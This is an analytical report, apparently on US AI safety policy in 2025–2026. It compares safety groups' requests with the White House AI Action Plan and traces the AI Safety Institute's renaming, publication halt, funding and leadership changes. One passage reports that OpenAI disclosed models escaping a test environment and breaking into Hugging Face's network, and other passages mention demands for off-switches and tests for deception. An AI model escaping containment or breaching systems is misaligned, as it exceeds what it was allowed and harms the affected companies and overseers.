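In the table, "adopted" means the plan contains essentially the requested action. "In part" means the White House pursued the same aim with a weaker or narrower measure. "Absent" means the plan recommends no action corresponding to the request.

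| Organisation | Request | Result | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements | Adopted | CAISI, its successor, evaluates models with developers |
| Anthropic | Develop national security tests for powerful models | Adopted | CAISI and security agencies build and update such tests |
| Anthropic | Tighten chip export controls, including on the H20, a chip made for sale to China | In part | Better enforcement and controls on chipmaking components, nothing on the H20 |
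| Anthropic | Restrict exports of certain model weights | Absent | Support for open-weight models |
| Anthropic | Help AI companies protect their models from theft | In part | Cooperation with developers, but no faster security clearances for their staff |
| Anthropic | Build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | In part | Faster permits and grid upgrades, no target |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Empower the AI Safety Institute to protect national security | Adopted | A leading role for CAISI in evaluation |
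| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Make safeguards against weapons of mass destruction a condition of federal contracts | Absent | A contract condition on ideological bias only |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Keep and strengthen the screening of DNA orders | Adopted | Screening and customer checks, with enforcement |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Get cloud companies to check their customers' identities more strictly | Absent | Nothing comparable |
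| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Have intelligence agencies help secure AI companies and test their defences | In part | Cooperation on security, no test attacks |
| Van Beek, Future of Life Institute | Halt development of systems that could escape human control | Absent | Research on control |
| Van Beek, Future of Life Institute | Require off-switches in all advanced AI systems | Absent | Nothing comparable |
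| Van Beek, Future of Life Institute | Make companies report critical security incidents within 72 hours | In part | Voluntary sharing of information |
| Van Beek, Future of Life Institute | Set up a whistleblower programme for the AI industry | Absent | Nothing comparable |
| Van Beek, Future of Life Institute | Ban models capable of superhuman persuasion | Absent | Nothing comparable |
| Van Beek, Future of Life Institute | Track job losses from AI state by state | In part | Federal studies of AI and employment |
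| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Create a centre for AI evaluation within NIST | Adopted | CAISI, which is part of NIST |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Fund research on the security and reliability of AI | Adopted | The DARPA programme and priority in the research strategy |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Study ways to verify where AI chips are | Adopted | A recommendation to explore location verification |
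| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Extend export controls to the H20 | Absent | Nothing on the H20 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Develop tests for deception and for the ability to automate AI research | Absent | Tests for weapons, cyber attacks and security flaws |

Of the 22 requests, the White House adopted seven, adopted six in part and left out nine. Eight of the nine it left out would have restricted American technology companies or exposed them to more scrutiny. Most of the adopted requests were for the government to learn something or build its own expertise. The exception is DNA screening, which imposes obligations on laboratories and their suppliers rather than technology companies.

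The last row of the table does not fit this explanation. Testing whether models deceive people or can automate AI research would have burdened developers little more than the tests CAISI already planned to run. But these tests concern loss of control, which the drafters treated only as a subject for long-term research. They were more willing to test for misuse of a model by terrorists than for bad behaviour by the model itself.

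Anthropic did well partly because it asked for little that would bind companies immediately. It thought the government first needed the capacity to gather evidence of critical national security risks, and that developers should have to test their models if the evidence showed such risks. A White House opposed to regulation could agree to build that capacity without committing to require testing.

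The Action Plan adopted none of the Future of Life Institute's six requests in full, although the institute had tried hard to appeal to the administration. Van Beek had advised John Thune, by then the Republican majority leader in the Senate, for 20 years. He presented loss of control as a threat to the presidency and proposed that the White House Faith Office help form a council of religious representatives to advise on AI. This is only one case, but Republican credentials and suitable language did not make up for asking for a moratorium.

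The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI a threat to human existence, likewise did not get its most distinctive request, coordination with China on governing AI. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* also asked for more expertise in government and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. The Action Plan supported more expertise but proposed countering China's influence in international bodies.

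### Why a match does not prove influence

Several ideas in the plan match what safety groups asked for, but its drafters could have found them in Congress without reading the groups' comments. The House committee had backed a bill in 2024 to authorise a centre similar to CAISI, and bills on DNA screening standards in 2024 and 2025. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force had recommended work on AI evaluation.

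Lutnick renamed and reorganised the AI Safety Institute in June, so the White House was confirming an earlier decision when it published the plan in July. Advocates may have influenced that decision, but the plan isn't evidence either way.

Commenters also adjusted their requests to suit the administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation organised its comment around the goals in Trump's January order. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that its proposed centre could replace the AI Safety Institute. A group that asks for what officials are likely to grant will score well in a table like this one, whether or not it influenced the plan.

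The scoring also involves judgement. A stricter scorer might count the request on chip location as only partly adopted, since the White House agreed to "explore" the idea and ignored the Institute's proposal for a chip registry. Counting more of the energy requests would make Anthropic look more successful.

A request's absence from the plan is just as ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute was sidelined if the drafters ignored its comment, but not if they read it carefully and decided that a moratorium would give China the lead.

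### How advocates judged the plan

Several advocates were pleased with the plan, which is surprising after Vance's remark about hand-wringing five months earlier. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic said that the plan's stronger safety testing was encouraging and that many of the recommendations reflected its own comment. It still wanted strict export controls and standards that would make companies more open about how they develop AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised "forward-thinking policies" that would increase oversight, and highlighted the research on interpretability and control.

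The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, listed several of its priorities that the White House had taken up, including location verification for chips. Its staff gave their own opinions in *IAPS Researchers React*. Policy director Jenny Marron thought the administration had shown awareness of the balance between risk and reward. Security researcher Christopher Covino found it promising that officials recognised that innovation depends on security. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the work on weapons risks, interpretability and standards, and wanted protection against such weapons to be a bipartisan priority.

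Groups with broader interests reacted similarly. The Institute for Security and Technology said in its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) that it was "heartened" to find many of the issues it works on in Trump's recent orders. The Federation of American Scientists saw promise in the plan's provisions on interpretability and national security risks.

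The main objections concerned state regulation and partisanship, and had little to do with catastrophe. The Federation disliked the attempt to discourage state regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that the funding penalty would alienate Republicans who value state autonomy, and that the demand for "objective" models would alienate Democrats concerned about misinformation. It worried that AI policy would become partisan, which would hurt a cause that needs votes from both parties.

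These reactions seem sincere, but organisations that hope to work with an administration have reasons to be polite about its plans. Claiming that the government took their advice also helps them with donors and members. Their praise for particular provisions is more informative than their general warmth, because anyone can check it against the text. The text supports what they said about research and evaluation. The plan was considerably better for them than the January orders, but it gave them almost nothing that companies would be required to follow.

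### What agencies had carried out

In January 2026, the House committee reviewed the plan's progress as it prepared to question Kratsios. Progress was clearest in science and computing. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that researchers can operate remotely, and had announced a centre to run a national pool of computing power for researchers. It was putting $75 million into open AI models for science, and the chipmaker Nvidia was adding $77 million.

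The committee had much less to report on safety. CAISI existed and had been assigned its tasks. The committee had passed the bill on DNA screening standards, but it was not yet law. The committee's paper repeats or summarises the White House's recommendations on the DARPA programme, the hackathon and incident response, without naming any funding, event or finished product. For DARPA, this is weak evidence of inaction, because the committee concentrated on agencies in its jurisdiction and DARPA belongs to the Pentagon.

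The new research strategy, which was supposed to prioritize interpretability and control, started slowly. The government asked for ideas in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan, and stopped taking them on 29 May, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. In January 2026, the committee could still cite only that request as progress.

The record for the rest of 2026 is clearest on testing, where it is mixed. Trump signed an order on testing in June, but by November the unit that was supposed to lead the evaluations and attract top researchers still lacked a permanent leader. The committee's January paper is too early to show whether DARPA or the agencies that fund biology acted later in the year. A DARPA call for proposals on interpretability, or new grant terms that require DNA screening, would show that they did.

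## What happened to the AI Safety Institute

Most of the model testing in the AI Action Plan depends on one small unit of the Commerce Department, the former AI Safety Institute. It kept its budget and continued testing models after Trump took office. But in 2026, White House officials restricted what it could publish and made the most important decisions about frontier models largely without it.

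Reports in early 2025 described staff cuts at NIST, the institute's parent agency, and instructions to outside research partners to remove the words "AI safety" from their agreements. Later public records don't directly confirm either claim. In June 2025, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, showed the agency's advisory committee a slide of leadership changes (NIST, 2025). It listed six other acting officials, including the heads of finance, legal affairs and standards coordination. That suggests heavy turnover in NIST's leadership, but the slide doesn't show how many jobs were lost at NIST or the institute.

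The partners belonged to the AI Safety Consortium, which the institute launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including universities, unions and non-profits. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and asked the existing members, by then about 280, to sign an amendment accepting the changes, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The partnership therefore did lose the word "safety", but more than a year after the first reports. Some of the subjects survived in the consortium's six new task groups, which include one on risks and impacts, one on chemical and biological security, and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. FedScoop noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or results, so it is hard to know whether the members had much influence even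 under Biden.

In late May 2025, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to give the institute more work on Chinese AI. ANI's *US lawmakers urge AI Safety Institute to counter China's growing AI threat* reported that they pointed to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. Lutnick announced the unit's new name and mandate about a week later. The letter may not have influenced his announcement, but it shows that members of both parties saw a use for the institute.

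### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said he would turn the institute into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The "standards" in the new name are NIST's ordinary business. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name, and the list of tasks refers to "security" instead.

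In his own comment, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he gave no example of either. The institute had never regulated anyone, because NIST's standards are voluntary and companies had volunteered for the institute's tests. The complaint fits Biden's reporting requirement better, since that requirement rested on a defence law, but Trump had already ended it. By "censorship" Lutnick may have meant government work on misinformation. A few weeks later, the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guide to AI risks.

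Lutnick then promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and that their systems would remain secure "to our national security standards". So he objected to how Biden's officials had used national security, but kept it as the reason for testing. A year later his department cited an undisclosed national security concern when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models. Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) complained in an August letter that the standards behind such interventions were opaque and unpredictable, which was close to Lutnick's own complaint about Biden.

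CAISI was to lead unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Focusing on demonstrable risks is reasonable for a measurement laboratory, because testers can give a model a hacking task and record whether it succeeds. But this focus favours dangers that already exist over those that researchers expect from later systems, and much of the advocates' case about loss of human control concerns later systems.

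The words "such as" leave the list open, though, so officials could have CAISI study loss of control without rewriting its mandate. That risk has since become easier to demonstrate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called this a "loss of control" and said it showed the urgency of CAISI's mission, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

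The oddest of CAISI's new tasks was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It was also to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. This work is closer to a trade negotiator's job than a laboratory's. One argument for giving it to CAISI is that people who test models for a living can tell when a foreign rule rests on a bad test, which diplomats often can't. But it weakens CAISI's credibility, because foreign governments have a reason to discount test results from a unit that also has orders to defend the companies whose models it tests.

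### The mandate before and after

Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, filled the institute's senior posts in 2024. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the institute's tasks at the time, including guidance on watermarks that identify content as AI-generated. Cooper (2024), in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, describes the appointees' jobs and quotes Raimondo on the importance of engaging civil society and working "in lockstep with our allies". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* compares the institute's mandates before and after the rebranding. It adds that the institute already talked to allies about fair conditions for companies abroad, so an interest in American business was not entirely new.

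| Task | AI Safety Institute in 2024 | CAISI in June 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for national security risks | A duty of the head of AI safety, Paul Christiano | Unclassified tests, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Kept |
| Guidelines | On safety, evaluation and red-teaming | On measuring and improving security | Kept, with "security" in place of "safety" |
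| Watermarking | Guidance on marking AI-generated content | No mention | Dropped |
| Civil society | Universities, unions and non-profits in the consortium | No mention; CAISI is industry's main contact | Dropped from the mandate, though the consortium survived |
| Allied governments | Joint work, including a partnership with Britain | No mention | Dropped from the mandate, though joint testing continued |
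| International standards | Aligning American guidance with global standards | Ensuring American dominance of the standards | Reversed |
| Foreign regulation | No such task | Guarding against burdensome rules | Added |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a main task | Testing their abilities, spread, backdoors and political influence | Added |

In June 2025 FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called the unit's main role "more or less the same". Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, disagreed in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025). She thought CAISI was abandoning the old mission of working with academics and civil society. Both are right about different things. The unit kept its central task of testing models, but Lutnick named only industry as its partner outside government.

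The change therefore hurt people worried about discrimination more than advocates worried about engineered pathogens, who kept the tests they had asked for. But by Oduro's account, the people worried about discrimination had been losing since the institute began under Biden, with AI safety already crowding out the public's more immediate problems. The working groups proposed at the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, included one on society and technology. Oduro asked for bias and discrimination to be part of every group's work, but that didn't happen, and the society group later became the "Safety & Security" group.

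### Evaluations and testing agreements

CAISI's best-known publications came from its new work on foreign systems. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that their censorship and weak security might endanger users (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it was eight months behind the best American models.

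These reports suited an administration that wanted to beat China, so their publication is weak evidence of CAISI's independence, but their contents are stronger evidence. CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that competed most strongly on price. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. An office that existed only to flatter American companies would probably have left that result out.

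CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems that agencies might buy, and signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, according to a NIST list of CAISI's work. The OpenMined agreement shows that a non-profit could still work formally with CAISI, despite the statement's emphasis on industry.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI extended its testing agreements beyond OpenAI and Anthropic to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which agreed to pre-release tests and joint security research, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. This was progress for advocates of pre-release testing, though the agreements were voluntary.

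The official announcement soon went offline. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says that White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they were completing an executive order on testing. The report does not say that any agreement was cancelled. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the unit who said in July that it was still testing frontier models. The article also names Paul Christiano as the unit's head of AI safety. If that was still correct, he had kept his federal post 18 months into Trump's term.

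Little is publicly known about what the tests found. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British AI Security Institute found, but none that CAISI found. Companies choose what to include in such documents, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. In that case, outsiders cannot judge how good its testing is.

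### The halt in publications

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's new order, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. Internal testing continued. The pause could be innocent, since agencies designing a common testing process may not want one of them to publish results on its own terms, and published assessments can reveal which attacks work.

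Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more control over testing. Some were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and working closely together. The White House mentioned security officials but not CAISI in the section on AI threats of a national security memorandum published the same week as the order.

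OpenAI was among CAISI's defenders in this dispute. It discussed the unit's importance with officials and published a proposal to give it more money and responsibility. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it also had an interest in the outcome, because a civilian unit that works by voluntary agreement is less likely to delay a product than a security agency. David Sacks, who was still an adviser, worried that testing would cause delays no matter who ran it.

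Despite the halt, CAISI could still publish in some cases. In late July, it and the British institute published a joint assessment of the dangers of Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment, which appears on a NIST news page, used ExploitBench, a set of hacking tests from Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

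Congressional Democrats sent the questions in two letters. On 3 August the five senators asked six senior officials which agencies evaluate frontier models and decide on restrictions, and what part CAISI plays. They also asked whether and in what capacity independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. That question bears directly on the advocates' access, since many of those experts work for non-profits or universities.

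On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why CAISI could not publish its assessments and why the announcement about the testing agreements had disappeared. Most of his letter, though, dealt with CAISI's work on Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. According to press reports he cited, CAISI's latest evaluations no longer contained such findings.

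The administration was no longer publishing results that its own plan had asked for. Officials may have had a diplomatic reason, or CAISI may have put its few staff on cyber testing instead. The gap is hard to explain as a favour to American companies, because they benefit when the government shows that Chinese rivals censor their models.

### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for weaknesses in software. AI models had begun to find them faster than anyone could fix them. Companies, utilities and banks report the weaknesses they find, and a team of government and industry engineers checks the reports, decides which are urgent and works on repairs. A White House official said one aim is to keep different organisations from scanning for the same flaws (Gold 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House declined to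 name the companies involved.

CAISI had no place in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. According to NDTV, this was notable because CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, was a participant, but two other accounts do not list Commerce. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* says the clearinghouse is run by the Treasury, Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) and the Pentagon. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* gives the list of members in Trump's June order, which adds the National Cyber Director and the head of the National Security Agency.

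This makes CAISI's absence weaker evidence that it was sidelined. The whole department was missing, and Gold Eagle repairs ordinary software, while CAISI measures what AI models can do. The clearinghouse also sends some of its reports through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Still, the omission is somewhat surprising, because NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws, and Lutnick put cybersecurity first in his list of demonstrable risks.

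Another part of the June order, which matters more for CAISI, covers early government access to frontier models and a classified process for benchmarking them. Lutnick had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so as testing became classified, the security agencies gained an advantage regardless of who was better at testing.

CAISI's role in the summer's main decisions is better evidence for the charge that it was sidelined than Gold Eagle is. CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, and its director had reportedly been briefed on that model's abilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest between Sacks, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. "CAISI isn't under threat. But it has been sidelined," it concluded. Transformer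 discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so its view of what CAISI deserves is close to the advocates' own. Its account of who made the decision doesn't depend on that view, but much of it relies on other outlets' reporting and unnamed sources.

### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Its regular budget therefore did not shrink under Trump, but it had to cover more, because Lutnick had added Chinese models, foreign regulation and international competition to the center's work.

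An Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November put CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reported a smaller gap, with the British institute receiving almost six times as much. It counted about $15 million for CAISI because it included a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also had more than three times as many staff.

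Government pay makes CAISI's shortage of experts worse. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts it needs could easily earn more at a private company. He hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government work, and agreed that this would take more money. His support matters because he speaks for the White House, which was otherwise reducing CAISI's role.

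Obernolte had sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, a figure Transformer attributes to a ceiling imposed by the House Appropriations Committee. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so passing the bill would not by itself double CAISI's budget.

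The bill would do more for CAISI's permanence than for its finances. Lutnick was able to rename the unit and rewrite its tasks with a press release because no statute protected its name or tasks. A law would limit his successors' ability to do the same. The bill would also commission a study of moving the unit out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate office within it. Some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department instead, because Commerce's job is to promote business, which may conflict with safety testing.

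### A second new name

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026 because Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence". He told reporters that one of the term's words was "fake". On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

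This change had less substance than the first. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and many safety advocates consider it the greatest danger. Trump's order defined the term the same way existing law defines artificial intelligence, so it did not give CAISSI the task of studying that danger. He did ask officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The order does not cover the wording of statutes, so if Congress passed Obernolte's bill as the committee approved it, the unit would need a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

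### The move toward the White House

On 12 October CNA relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to run the unit with him. But a White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

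If the Commerce official was right, the White House helped run the unit from about April. Cairncross's instruction to stop publishing in June would then have come from one of the unit's own managers. Lutnick would also have given up some control willingly, at least at first.

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House", citing two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. This fits the October report, though the Associated Press did not name the office or confirm that anyone had changed jobs. Formally, CAISSI remained in the Commerce Department, with the head of NIST as its acting director. It had never been legally independent, since the Commerce Secretary, a presidential appointee, could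 always overrule it. But an informal arrangement is harder for Congress to follow, because no published order sets out who instructs whom.

Critics fear that officials will change or bury inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan experts in charge. According to the longer version of the ABC News story, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thought the administration was turning model safety into a national security matter that justified secrecy and made consumer protection, privacy and civil rights secondary. He said decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public.

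There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result. There is much stronger evidence, though from unnamed sources, that White House officials have controlled what the unit publishes. For outsiders, withholding a sound assessment may have much the same effect as altering it, because safety advocates at non-profits depend on accurate, published tests for their arguments.

Others argue that the White House can give the unit prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios's testimony supports this view, as does the June decision on Anthropic's models. Most of the people who made that decision worked in or near the White House, and CAISI's test results seem to have counted for little from outside it. The promised money had not arrived by November, when the allocation was still $10 million, but it would be unfair to expect a new reporting line to change the budget within weeks.

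Giving the unit more influence would also not settle what it is for. Anthropic and OpenAI were both promoting outside firms to check their safety practices, although the companies can limit those firms' access or stop hiring them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies arrange their own. CAISSI could still do technical work. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that there is no standard method for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made while booking it.

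Britain offers some support for the argument that closeness helps. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute's findings still reach the public, including in the documents American companies publish with their models. CAISI's leaders, if the October report was right, would answer to Cairncross, who had told them in June to stop publishing.

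## Appointments and dismissals in AI posts

Most of the people Trump first chose to run AI policy came from technology companies or venture capital, and none was known as an AI safety advocate. The change of party could explain those choices, but it is a weaker explanation for a dismissal in April 2026. The Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, and the White House reportedly forced him out on his fourth day.

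### The first AI team

David Sacks, the first AI czar, co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and hosts a podcast. He was a special government employee, a status for temporary and part-time staff that limited him to 130 days of service. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he could stay until March 2026 because he did not serve those days consecutively.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then an executive at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser for AI, was a former Twitter executive who advised Elon Musk when Musk bought the platform. He announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role*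 (2026).

Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, had been the founding director of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office before she returned to the White House in January 2025. She left soon after the AI Action Plan came out that July, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, left at about the same time. He said nobody had pushed him out and that he had no policy disagreement with the administration.

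By July 2026, Kratsios was the only one of these five still in his original post. Those who left included Sacks and Krishnan, whom Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described as the architects of Trump's AI agenda. Schwartz, in *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, blamed staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views for upsetting the administration's plans to avoid regulation. Because so many supporters of those plans also left, a departure alone is not a sign that someone wanted safety advocates out.

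The officials who gained influence were not safety advocates either. Axios named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, among others. Lutnick and Bessent had made their careers in finance, and Wiles is a political strategist. One of Axios's sources said that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted Bessent "as a sober actor". Hindustan Times reported that he had also pushed to give security more weight in model testing. Advocates of testing therefore had a more sympathetic listener in Bessent than they had had in Sacks.

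Sacks's old post stayed empty for about six months. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* noted that nobody had replaced him by late July. Trump gave Jay Clayton the lead on AI in October.

### Sacks's investments and the advisory council

Federal ethics law normally bars officials from decisions that affect their own investments, unless the government grants them a waiver. Sacks obtained waivers to keep stakes in AI and crypto companies while he shaped policy on both, according to The Slop's *Sacks Out*, relaying an earlier TechCrunch report. Ethics experts and members of Congress criticised the arrangement.

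The waivers don't show that Sacks opposed regulation for financial gain. Many people who own no stake in AI companies hold the same opinions. Without knowing what he owned, it is also hard to tell which rules would have cost him money. Compulsory testing might delay a large developer's next model and reduce the value of a stake in that developer, but it might help an investor in competing start-ups.

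Sacks's position in July 2026 would have suited the second kind of investor. Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese AI models, which many American companies use because they are cheap. Sacks replied that the restrictions would mainly serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" and accused of trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Vance had asked in Paris who benefits from a rule, and it is just as fair to ask who benefits when an official with investments in an industry argues against one.

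Sacks remained influential after March, including in the dispute over a testing order that the White House cancelled in May. He and Kratsios became co-chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts and executives. Its members include Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. None of these four men is known for work on AI safety. Meta and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, both took part in the 2024 lobbying campaign against strict rules for advanced models.

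The council advises on all of science and technology, so it has no particular need for a specialist in AI catastrophe, and the president can ignore its advice. Its membership became more important when Trump commissioned it to write a report on the risks of AI, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) mentioned in November. The members can still invite safety researchers to help. If they don't, the government's account of the risks will come from a group led by two men who spent 2025 arguing for fewer rules.

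### Collin Burns

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, within weeks of the inauguration. Biden's Commerce Secretary had appointed her, so her departure was ordinary for a change of government. The dismissal in 2026 was different because Trump's officials had chosen the man who lost the job.

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had published research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. That problem is central to the advocates' worries about loss of control. Lutnick did not mention it in CAISI's mandate, so Burns would have brought expertise the unit had not been asked to seek.

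Burns started work on Monday, 20 April 2026. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the fullest account of what happened next, a Washington Post report that relies on unnamed sources. One source said Burns was asked on Thursday afternoon to resign. Two said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, and one of those two added that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises the Post's report more bluntly, saying the White House removed him after it realised where he had worked.

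The Commerce Department gave its account to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The official gave no reason for the decision, and no other official explanation has become public.

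| Account | Had Burns started? | Who ended the appointment? | How? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, quoted by Slashdot | Yes | The White House | It asked him to resign | His work at Anthropic |
| Commerce Department, in Mitchell | He was still onboarding | The Commerce Department | It selected someone else | A "different direction" |
| Wall Street Journal, in Hindustan Times | Yes, days earlier | The White House | It asked him to resign | Some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic |
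| Associated Press, in ABC News | Yes | Not specified | Dismissal | None |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. New employees often spend their first days on paperwork, so Burns could have been at work and still onboarding. "Fired" and "asked to resign" mean much the same thing when superiors make the request in someone's first week. The Daily Signal wrote that Burns would leave CAISI and later corrected this, which suggests some confusion about whether he had formally taken up the post.

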